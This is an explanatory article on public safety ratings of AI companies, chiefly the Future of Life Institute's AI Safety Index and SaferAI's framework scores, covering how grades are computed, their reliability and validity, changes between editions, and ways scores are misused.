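# Public safety ratings of AI companies: what they measure and how they are used

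## What is a public safety rating of an AI company?

A public safety rating is a grade or score that an outside organisation publishes on how an AI company manages the risks of its systems, so that readers can compare the company with its competitors. The raters are mostly nonprofits and university groups, and they work mainly from what the companies make public. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, ranked first of nine companies with a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed.

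Anthropic's C+ indicates that seven outside experts, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, judged its documented practices to be better than those of eight competitors but still mediocre, because the panel graded against fixed standards and not on a curve. The C+ averages grades for very different things, including a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for "existential safety", meaning the company's preparations for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

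Readers can infer little more than that from a rating. The Future of Life Institute says it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its rating also leaves out some important practices. For example, the panel could not grade spending on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) because companies rarely disclose it. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for corporate technology buyers, warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

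### Ratings, benchmarks, audits and compliance checks

A safety rating assesses a company. The rater picks a set of indicators, such as whether outside experts tested a model before release or whether staff can report dangers without retaliation, and combines the findings into a score.

A benchmark evaluates AI models rather than the companies that make them. Testers give several models the same tasks and record how each one does. For example, the research group FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and broke two of them for under $300 each (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on another such project, which compares how models behave as autonomous agents. A company's rating can include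 benchmark results. The AI Safety Index counts several benchmarks, including Stanford's HELM Safety, under "current harms", along with items on user privacy, watermarking and military work.

An auditor has the access to read a company's internal records, question its staff or rerun its tests, and so can find errors in the company's public account of itself. None of the raters discussed here works that way. The Index does treat audits by others as good practice, and one of its reviewers faulted Anthropic for having "no independent audit".

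A legal compliance check establishes whether a company has met a duty set by a law or a binding agreement. In principle the answer is yes or no, but people sometimes present these checks as grades. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' website, marks OpenAI against the memorandum it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The memorandum gave the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, a year to appoint one director who does not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners accept that this met the requirement but add that OpenAI missed the intent. Their assessment therefore combines a finding that anyone can check against the memorandum with their own opinion about intent.

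### The main raters

AI companies have been scored side by side since at least October 2023. That month, shortly before its AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 best practices for developers of the most capable models, and six companies released their safety policies on the same day at its request. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, from a Cambridge research centre, compared the policies with the list. Fifteen researchers gave each policy two points for every practice it met, one for every practice it might meet, and none for the rest. Anthropic came first with 82% and Meta last with 48%.

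Most of the points Anthropic lost were for data handling, apparently because it read a question about training data as being about user data only. The reviewers could grade only the answer they were given, so the lost points may not reflect what Anthropic actually did with its training data. Any rater that works from documents runs the same risk.

Four ratings of AI companies come up often. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, started its Index in 2024 with six companies and now publishes it about every six months. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, based its ratings on established risk management and the practices of AI developers, as described in its *Towards quantitative AI risk management*. On its scale, only a grade above 4 out of 5 counts as "strong". *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study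 Says* (Chow, 2024) reported the first results in TIME on 2 October 2024. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, and xAI scored zero. SaferAI's Siméon Campos said the ratings would fill a gap while governments made no such assessments themselves.

SaferAI changed its scale within a year. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes 65 criteria scored from 0%, where a company's safety document does not mention the principle, to 100%, for exemplary implementation. Comparing a 2.2 from the first edition with a percentage from the later one therefore does not show whether a company improved or declined.

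AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who also co-wrote the 2023 review. The launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, calls the project "unincorporated, unfunded" and unaffiliated. In the July 2025 version, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave seven companies percentage scores in seven weighted categories. Google DeepMind scored 26% on planning for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four 0%. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the redesigned site, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling "great about the numbers" and to seeing the site mostly as a collection of information.

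The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores how much developers of foundation models disclose about how they built their models and how people use them. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. In the first edition, the highest scores among ten companies ranged from 47 to 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The third edition covers thirteen companies, with a mean score of 41 and a range from 14 for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney to 95 for IBM, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), states that the aim is to quantify transparency. The index is only loosely a safety rating, since a developer can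 in principle earn points by fully describing a poor practice. It belongs here because people cite it alongside the other ratings, and because much of what those ratings score is also disclosure.

| Rating | Publisher | First edition | Latest edition | What the rater examines | Form of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | November 2024 | July 2026 | Practices of nine companies, by 37 indicators in six domains | Letter from A+ to F, with a number from 4.3 to 0 |
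| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | October 2024 | July 2026 | Companies' published risk-management documents | 0 to 5 in 2024, percentage in 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | 2024 | September 2025 | Actions that could avert catastrophic risks | Weighted percentage |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford CRFM | October 2023 | December 2025 | What developers disclose, by 100 indicators | Points out of 100 |

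### Safety frameworks and system cards

Raters draw much of their evidence from two kinds of company document. One is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted a framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks by December 2025.

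In most of these frameworks, the company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests whether its models are getting close to it, and commits to stronger protections if they are. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, for instance, requires tighter security for a model's weights and tighter safeguards on its use if the model could significantly help people with an ordinary undergraduate science background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development.

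But a company can rewrite its framework. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their danger thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

A system card, or model card, is the document a company publishes with a particular model to describe its capabilities, limits and safety tests. If the framework promises a test for help with biological weapons, a reader would look for the result in the system card. A rater can compare the two documents and notice a missing test. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the company ran a reported test well, since the company writes both. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), by a group of independent experts, judged that implementation of the frameworks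 "can be mixed".

Frameworks began as voluntary statements, but laws now address them. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Companies may also sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, and the Code specifies some of what a signatory's framework must contain. Under Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, a signatory must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached.

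California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The requirement to comply matters most, because a developer that ignores its own framework now risks breaking the law as well as its own commitment. The Future of Life Institute also shows its reviewers other state laws, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

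A rating is still not a compliance check, so neither a good grade nor an F shows whether a company has obeyed the law. California's law requires a developer to describe its approach to danger thresholds but does not set the thresholds, so a company could comply with a framework that raters consider poor. The Institute gives its panel the legal provisions as background and tells reviewers to use their own judgement.

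### Reliability and validity

Suppose a city guide grades restaurant kitchens for hygiene using the cleaning manuals that restaurants send in. The grades are reliable if two graders give the same manual the same grade, or if one grader gives it the same grade again a month later. They are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure, which is hygiene. Grades can be reliable without being valid, since every grader may agree that a manual is excellent even if nobody in the kitchen follows it.

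One way to check the guide's validity is to compare it with another guide that claims to grade hygiene. Agreement between separate measures of the same thing is called convergent validity. It is fairly easy to check, but it proves little if both sets of grades come from the same manuals. It is better to compare the grades with something diners care about, such as bacteria on the worktops or cases of food poisoning. Agreement between a score and an outcome like these is called criterion validity. For AI companies, the outcomes would be the results of safeguard tests and recorded incidents.

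Some AI safety ratings share criteria and evidence. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence. It also takes part of its record of safety research from AI Lab Watch. The institute's own panel assigns the grades, but if the three raters produce similar rankings, some of the similarity comes from this shared material.

Benchmarks have their own validity problem. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list "proxy task validity" among the assumptions behind AI evaluations, meaning that a test task must properly represent the dangerous task that testers cannot or should not try. They want regulators to require developers to state and defend such assumptions.

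Complaints about ratings are often about validity. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, releases models as open weights that customers can download and alter. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company objected that the Index penalises this approach, since customers can build in the safety controls that their own setting requires. If Mistral is right, part of its F reflects how it releases models rather than a failure to manage risk. Open-weight models fared worst in the tracker that Whitehead described, which counts against Mistral's position. But testing a model doesn't show what controls a customer might add, so settling the question would require finding out how many customers actually add them.

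### When the use of a score is misuse

Misusing a rating means using a score to support a claim it cannot justify, or hiding a fact about the score that would change how people read it. The same test applies to companies, campaigners, journalists and raters. A use that fits none of the four descriptions below is not misuse, even if it looks self-serving.

People may present a company's rank relative to other companies as proof that it is safe. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) opens by calling Anthropic "The safest AI company in the world", citing independent experts. Those experts had compared the practices of nine companies and given the best of them a C+. Critics can overstate a score as easily as advertisers can. Krishan's purpose was to criticise Anthropic's military work, though the headline does put "safest" in quotation marks.

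Presenting a partial score as the overall rating is also misuse. Anthropic would misuse its rating if it advertised its B+ for information sharing as its safety grade and left out its D+ for existential safety. IBM would misuse its score of 95 for transparency if it cited it as proof that its models are safe.

Scores also go out of date. OpenAI received a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December. The July 2026 grade table lists it at C, although C+ still appears in one passage of the same report. Quoting the 2025 grade without its date, as if it were current, would be misuse.

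The last form is an undisclosed interest, where a person who gains from a score cites it as if they were neutral. An interest that is disclosed does not count. Axios told its readers that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and the Institute can cite its own Index to support that cause so long as its audience knows who made it. eWEEK carries a notice that its publisher receives payment from some companies whose products appear on the site. Readers may trust its account of the grades a little less because of those payments, but the article does not fall under this form because the notice discloses them.

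## How does the AI Safety Index arrive at a letter grade?

For the AI Safety Index, each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per area of its safety work. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades into a score for each of six areas, then averages those six scores to get the overall grade. The Index's 37 indicators are headings under which the Institute files its evidence, and reviewers don't grade them individually. A reviewer who grades every area therefore gives a company six grades, though Axios's report that reviewers "assigned grades across 37 indicators" could be read as meaning 37.

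### From company list to grading sheet

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute first chose which companies to grade. It consulted the 11 April 2026 leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks AI models, checked which companies were still investing in frontier models, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its continuing research. The regional requirement is new and probably explains why the Institute added Mistral.

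Staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June, most of it from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. Later that month, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model and the US government ordered its suspension. Both events appear in the report's introduction but came too late to affect the grades.

On 20 April, the Institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey. It covered whistleblowing, outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. Two questions now cover a company's financial and other ties to its outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time xAI had not answered since the Index began.

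Staff arranged all this into grading sheets for six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators) covers the tests a company has run on its current models, and whether outsiders took part or checked the results.
- **Current harms** (9) combines safety benchmarks with privacy, watermarking, protection against customers retraining a model to remove its safeguards, serious incidents and military work.
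- **Safety frameworks** (4) covers how a company's published policy identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk.
- **Existential safety** (4) covers strategy for controlling future systems, monitoring of models used inside the company, and safety research, both the company's own and what it supports elsewhere.
- **Governance and accountability** (4) has one indicator on legal structure and three on whistleblowing.
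- **Information sharing** (10) ranges from publishing system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its model) to signing voluntary agreements, reporting incidents and taking positions on safety laws.

Seven experts received the sheets on 3 June. They were volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, and each graded only the domains close to their expertise. Within a domain, reviewers gave each company a letter grade based on fixed standards and could add a short justification.

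The reviewers also decided how much each indicator should count. On governance, for example, the panel thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent, and Meta's average grade was D+. A reviewer who gave more weight to the written policy would grade Meta higher than one who gave more weight to its record, and both would be following the instructions. The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping them consistent with one another.

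To average the letters, the Institute converts them to points on the American college scale. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and nothing for an F. Most steps are worth 0.3 or 0.4, but the step from D- to F costs 0.7. These are the results for July 2026:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
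|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
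| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

### Working the arithmetic

A reader cannot reproduce the overall scores by averaging these letters. Anthropic's six letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. OpenAI's are worth 2.3, 2.0, 2.3, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.7, which average 2.10, but its published score is 2.28. The published score is higher than the average for all nine companies, with differences ranging from 0.06 for Google DeepMind to 0.31 for Z.ai.

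The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 report, published that December, gives each domain's score to two decimal places. Anthropic's scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74. Their average is 2.67, which matches the published figure, and the same calculation reproduces the other seven companies' figures to within rounding. The six domains therefore count equally, and the missing points are lost when the Institute converts each domain score to a letter.

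The Index rounds down, giving each company the highest letter grade whose point value its score has reached. In the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind scored 2.68 for risk assessment, 0.02 short of a B-, and received a C+. xAI scored 0.57 for current harms and received an F, although its score was much closer to a D- than to zero. The Institute doesn't spell out this rule beyond calling the point values "grade boundaries", but the rule fits all 48 domain grades in that edition and the overall grades in all four editions.

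Each letter in the table is therefore a minimum, so Anthropic's six letters are compatible with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. The rounding can also hide which company is ahead. The Institute says OpenAI leads in risk assessment, but the table shows the same C+ for three companies.

Reviewers can also disagree about a domain where the final grade is an F. Mistral's overall score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 2.0. Its D- for information sharing can account for less than half of that, so the rest must come from the five domains where it has an F. A reviewer's F is worth zero points, so at least one reviewer must have given Mistral a passing grade in one of those domains.

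### How far did OpenAI fall?

OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025 and received a C+. In July 2026 it scored 2.28 and received a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C because it stayed just above 2.0. In the Institute's table, OpenAI has the same downward arrow as xAI, whose score fell by 0.52, while Google DeepMind has no arrow.

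If three reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company's grade by a single step, from C+ to C, the domain score falls by 0.1 and the overall score by about 0.017. Two such changes would account for OpenAI's whole fall of 0.03. A headline saying that OpenAI's grade had dropped would be accurate, but a drop this small is weak evidence that the company had become less careful.

OpenAI's domain grades changed much more than its total. Its risk assessment score fell from 3.00 to below 2.7, and its governance score from 2.54 to below 2.3. Its existential safety score rose from 1.00 to at least 1.3, and its current harms score from 1.77 to at least 2.0. These gains offset most of the losses, so the domain grades are a better guide than the total to what changed at OpenAI, or in the panel's view of it.

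### The choice of equal weights

Because the index averages its domains equally, an indicator in a small domain counts for more than one in a large domain. If reviewers give equal weight to the indicators within each domain, each of the four existential safety indicators counts two and a half times as much as each of the ten on information sharing.

Existential safety is also the domain whose inclusion is easiest to dispute. The Institute notes that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it, but argues that planning for such risks has become urgent. Every company scores badly in it, which lowers every total. Without it, Anthropic's score in December 2025 would have been 2.96, a B-, while OpenAI would have kept its C+ with 2.57 and Google DeepMind its C with 2.26. All eight companies would have finished in the same order. Someone who rejects the domain therefore has some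 reason to dispute how harsh the grades are, but much less reason to dispute the ranking, at least for that edition.

### What the confidential grades would show

The Institute publishes average grades and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. It also quotes from reviewers' comments, which show that they sometimes disagreed but not how far apart their grades were. For example, some reviewers found little to evaluate on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

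Neither report's account of the grading gives the number of reviewers for each domain. The Institute required at least three in December 2025, but the description of the July 2026 method includes no minimum.

The eight scores for current harms in December 2025, which include 2.43, 1.77 and 0.57, are all possible averages of three reviewers' letter grades, though there may have been more reviewers. If there were three, the grades behind xAI's 0.57 added up to 1.7 points. The same score could come from a D, a D- and an F, which would mean the reviewers broadly agreed that xAI was doing badly, or from a C- and two Fs, which would be a serious disagreement. Readers can work out the individual grades only when the score is exactly zero, which means every reviewer who graded the company gave it an F. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud both scored zero on existential safety in that edition.

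Without each reviewer's separate grades, nobody outside the Institute can calculate a margin of error. The usual method is to divide the standard deviation of the grades in a domain (a measure of their spread) by the square root of the number of reviewers. In a hypothetical case, if four reviewers graded every domain and their grades had a standard deviation of 0.6, or about two grade steps, each domain score would have a standard error of 0.3 and the overall score would have one of about 0.12. OpenAI's loss of 0.03 would be far too small to distinguish from chance. The true error would probably be larger than 0.12, because a strict reviewer who grades several domains lowers all of their scores together.

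The gap between two companies in the same edition can be reliable even when each score is uncertain, because a strict reviewer marks both of them down. OpenAI finished 0.27 ahead of Google DeepMind in July 2026. That gap deserves some confidence if every reviewer put OpenAI ahead, but much less if they split evenly and one enthusiastic reviewer made the difference. Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud is too small to read anything into. Large gaps are safer to interpret. The choice of reviewers could fully explain the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 only if the panel were more divided than its published comments suggest.

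### Slips in the July 2026 report

The report contains several inconsistencies. It states that no company scores above a C- in existential safety, and the summary and the Future of Life Institute's web page repeat this. The statement is true, but it implies that at least one company received a C-, when the best grade in the table is a D+. The report introduces "eight companies" and then names nine. It describes a survey of 35 questions, but the section headings in its appendix add up to 34. The grading scale on the web page has only whole letters, so it does not include a C+.

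The description of the governance domain also refers to how openly companies share information and to their messaging on legislation, although the information sharing domain now covers both.

None of these small errors changes a score. The most awkward is in the results chapter, which still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ beside its score of 2.28. A journalist who relied on that grade would wrongly report that it had not changed.

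### Changes between editions

The Future of Life Institute presents the Index as a way to follow companies over time, but it has changed the companies, indicators and panel in every edition since the first, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). That document is dated 11 December 2024, although the Institute's list of past editions places it in November.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
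|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
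| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 (F) |

The leading companies' scores rose most between the first two editions, when the Future of Life Institute cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and shortened the survey. OpenAI gained 0.78 and Anthropic 0.51. Both companies may have improved, but some or all of the gains could have come from the change in indicators.

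In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attack, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and three indicators for signing voluntary commitments. It also moved lobbying, which had been one of five governance indicators in the July 2025 edition, to information sharing. Meta then came last in information sharing, partly because it lobbied against safety laws, though in the July edition that lobbying would have counted against its governance grade.

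OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B to C- in the same edition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* attributed lower scores in that domain "in no small part" to recent incidents involving ChatGPT. Those incidents may well explain OpenAI's fall, but they are a poor explanation for the drops at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. None of the domain's seven indicators covered incidents at the time, so either the reviewers considered evidence outside the indicators or the new benchmarks contributed to the lower scores. The Institute added an indicator for major incidents only in July 2026, together with the one on military use.

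The Chinese companies' scores need similar caution. In July 2025 the Institute called its method "rather Western-centric" because it judged companies that answer to binding national rules by their voluntary self-governance and public documents. For the next edition, the Institute gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation. Z.ai's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02. The Institute also reported changes at the companies themselves, such as DeepSeek's contribution to national safety standards, so the briefing may not explain the whole rise. Both scores fell in July 2026, when reviewers still had the briefing.

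The panel has changed as well. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four of the Future of Life Institute's panels. Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh were on the first panel but not the second. Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined for the second, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng for the third, and Robert Trager for the fourth. Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman were no longer listed for the fourth.

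The Institute describes the latest panel as largely unchanged, and six of its seven members had graded before. But each domain has so few reviewers that replacing one can noticeably change the scores. If a new reviewer graded three domains, each with four reviewers, and was one step stricter than their predecessor, every company's overall score would fall by about 0.04, more than OpenAI lost.

xAI's total score fell by 0.52 between December 2025 and July 2026. Most of the loss came from domains other than current harms, above all information sharing, where xAI went from 2.20 to below 1.3 in the edition for which it stopped answering the survey. A stricter panel would not explain the drop, because Anthropic lost only 0.01 over the same period. The new indicator on incidents can't explain much of it either. xAI already had only 0.57 for current harms, so a fall to zero there would have taken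 less than 0.10 off its total.

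## How are companies' written safety policies and disclosures scored?

SaferAI rates a company by scoring its safety framework against 65 criteria, each with a fixed weight. Its staff score each criterion separately, unlike the AI Safety Index's reviewers, and publish their reasons. Readers can therefore trace a company's percentage back to sentences in its framework. However, a company gets no credit for good practices that its framework leaves out.

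### SaferAI's 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, grouped into four dimensions that are each worth a quarter of the total. The criteria are based on work by Siméon Campos and several co-authors, who in 2025 adapted to AI the methods that aviation, nuclear power and finance developed over decades to manage rare but very serious failures.

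Risk identification covers how a company lists known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm. For risk analysis and evaluation, the company should state how much risk it will accept and translate that into pairs of measurable thresholds. Each pair has a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous a model has become, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the protections work. For instance, a company might write that once a model can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a pathogen, its filters must block 99.9% of requests for that help. If the company can't meet the second threshold, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

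Risk treatment covers protections, including security against theft, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that the model is safe if those fall short. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who checks them, and what the public is told.

SaferAI has a checklist for each criterion and scores the framework in seven steps:

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the criterion |
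| 10% | A bare mention, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Limited information, with some sign that the company has begun planning |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including on unusual cases |
| 100% | Exemplary treatment of every aspect |

SaferAI made the scoring steps smaller at both ends because it thought distinguishing a bare mention from no mention requires more precision than distinguishing between two middling answers.

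A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it. One purpose of a framework is to let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger appears, and they can't hold a company to a plan that it has left optional. Google DeepMind loses points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". But firm wording carries legal risk. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend "may" even if the company fully intends to act.

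For some criteria, a company can reach the same goal in more than one way, and SaferAI counts only the one that scores highest. A company that doesn't commit to rigorous evaluations of its own can still get full marks by committing to have outsiders do them.

One researcher drafted the scores for three of the dimensions, and another drafted those for governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but measuring their reliability would require at least two people to score the same frameworks independently. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, with quotations from the frameworks, so an outsider could do the second scoring.

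### Scoring a statement on risk tolerance

Criterion 2.1.1.1 requires a company to define its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. The checklist suggests economic damage as a measure for cyberattacks and the number of deaths for chemical and biological weapons. Describing a scenario is enough, and the company may use the same tolerance for every type of risk.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That deserves more than 0%, because OpenAI has stated which outcomes it wants to prevent and put numbers on them. But it hasn't stated its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk of those outcomes it would accept. Its definition fits both a 1% chance of thousands of deaths and a one-in-a-million chance, which are very different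 risks. On a strict reading, this points to a score of 10% or perhaps 25%.

SaferAI's graders, Stelling and colleagues, gave all twelve companies less than 25% for defining risk tolerances. They criticised thresholds that use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A more generous grader might give OpenAI 50%, because its definition of "severe" does have measurable conditions and a criterion that accepts a scenario shouldn't also require a probability.

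A company could score well on either reading by promising not to release a model if it estimates more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model will contribute to an attack killing 1,000 people. If it later raised the limit to 1 in 1,000, everyone could see that it had lowered its standard.

A company's score can depend as much on which document the raters choose as on how they read it. Anthropic has two safety documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework that it published in December 2025. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy because it considered that document more comprehensive. But the Compliance Framework, in the version that the Future of Life Institute summarises, gives figures for the large-scale harms it covers, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. It also covers cyberattacks,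 for which the scaling policy has no capability threshold. Anthropic might have scored higher on a few criteria if SaferAI had read the two documents together.

The graders also judged companies' reasons for leaving out some risks. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, says it excludes nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because the methods for researching them are immature. Yet only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. The graders evidently found Cohere's explanation inadequate, even though SaferAI says its criteria check whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is.

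### From criteria to a total

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) lists scores on SaferAI's governance criteria for five companies as of July 2025. These are the four criteria on decision-making:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear owner for every key risk | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| A management risk committee that meets regularly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
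| A protocol for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Procedures for escalating incidents | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Decision-making score | 44% | 28% | 13% | 30% | 40% |

The four criteria count equally, so Anthropic's 44% is the average of 25, 0, 75 and 75. Decision-making is a quarter of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so each criterion makes up about 1.6% of the total. If Anthropic described a management risk committee well enough to score 75% on that criterion, its total would rise by about 1.2 points.

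The same table can illustrate the peer ceiling, the score a company would get by adopting the best provision any rated company has for each criterion. A company that named risk owners as clearly as xAI, had a committee like Meta's and copied the other two procedures from Anthropic would score 62.5% for decision-making, while none of the five companies scores above 44%.

### Scores for twelve companies

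Stelling and colleagues did this calculation for all 65 criteria and twelve companies and found a peer ceiling of 54%. The median company scored 18%.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
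| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

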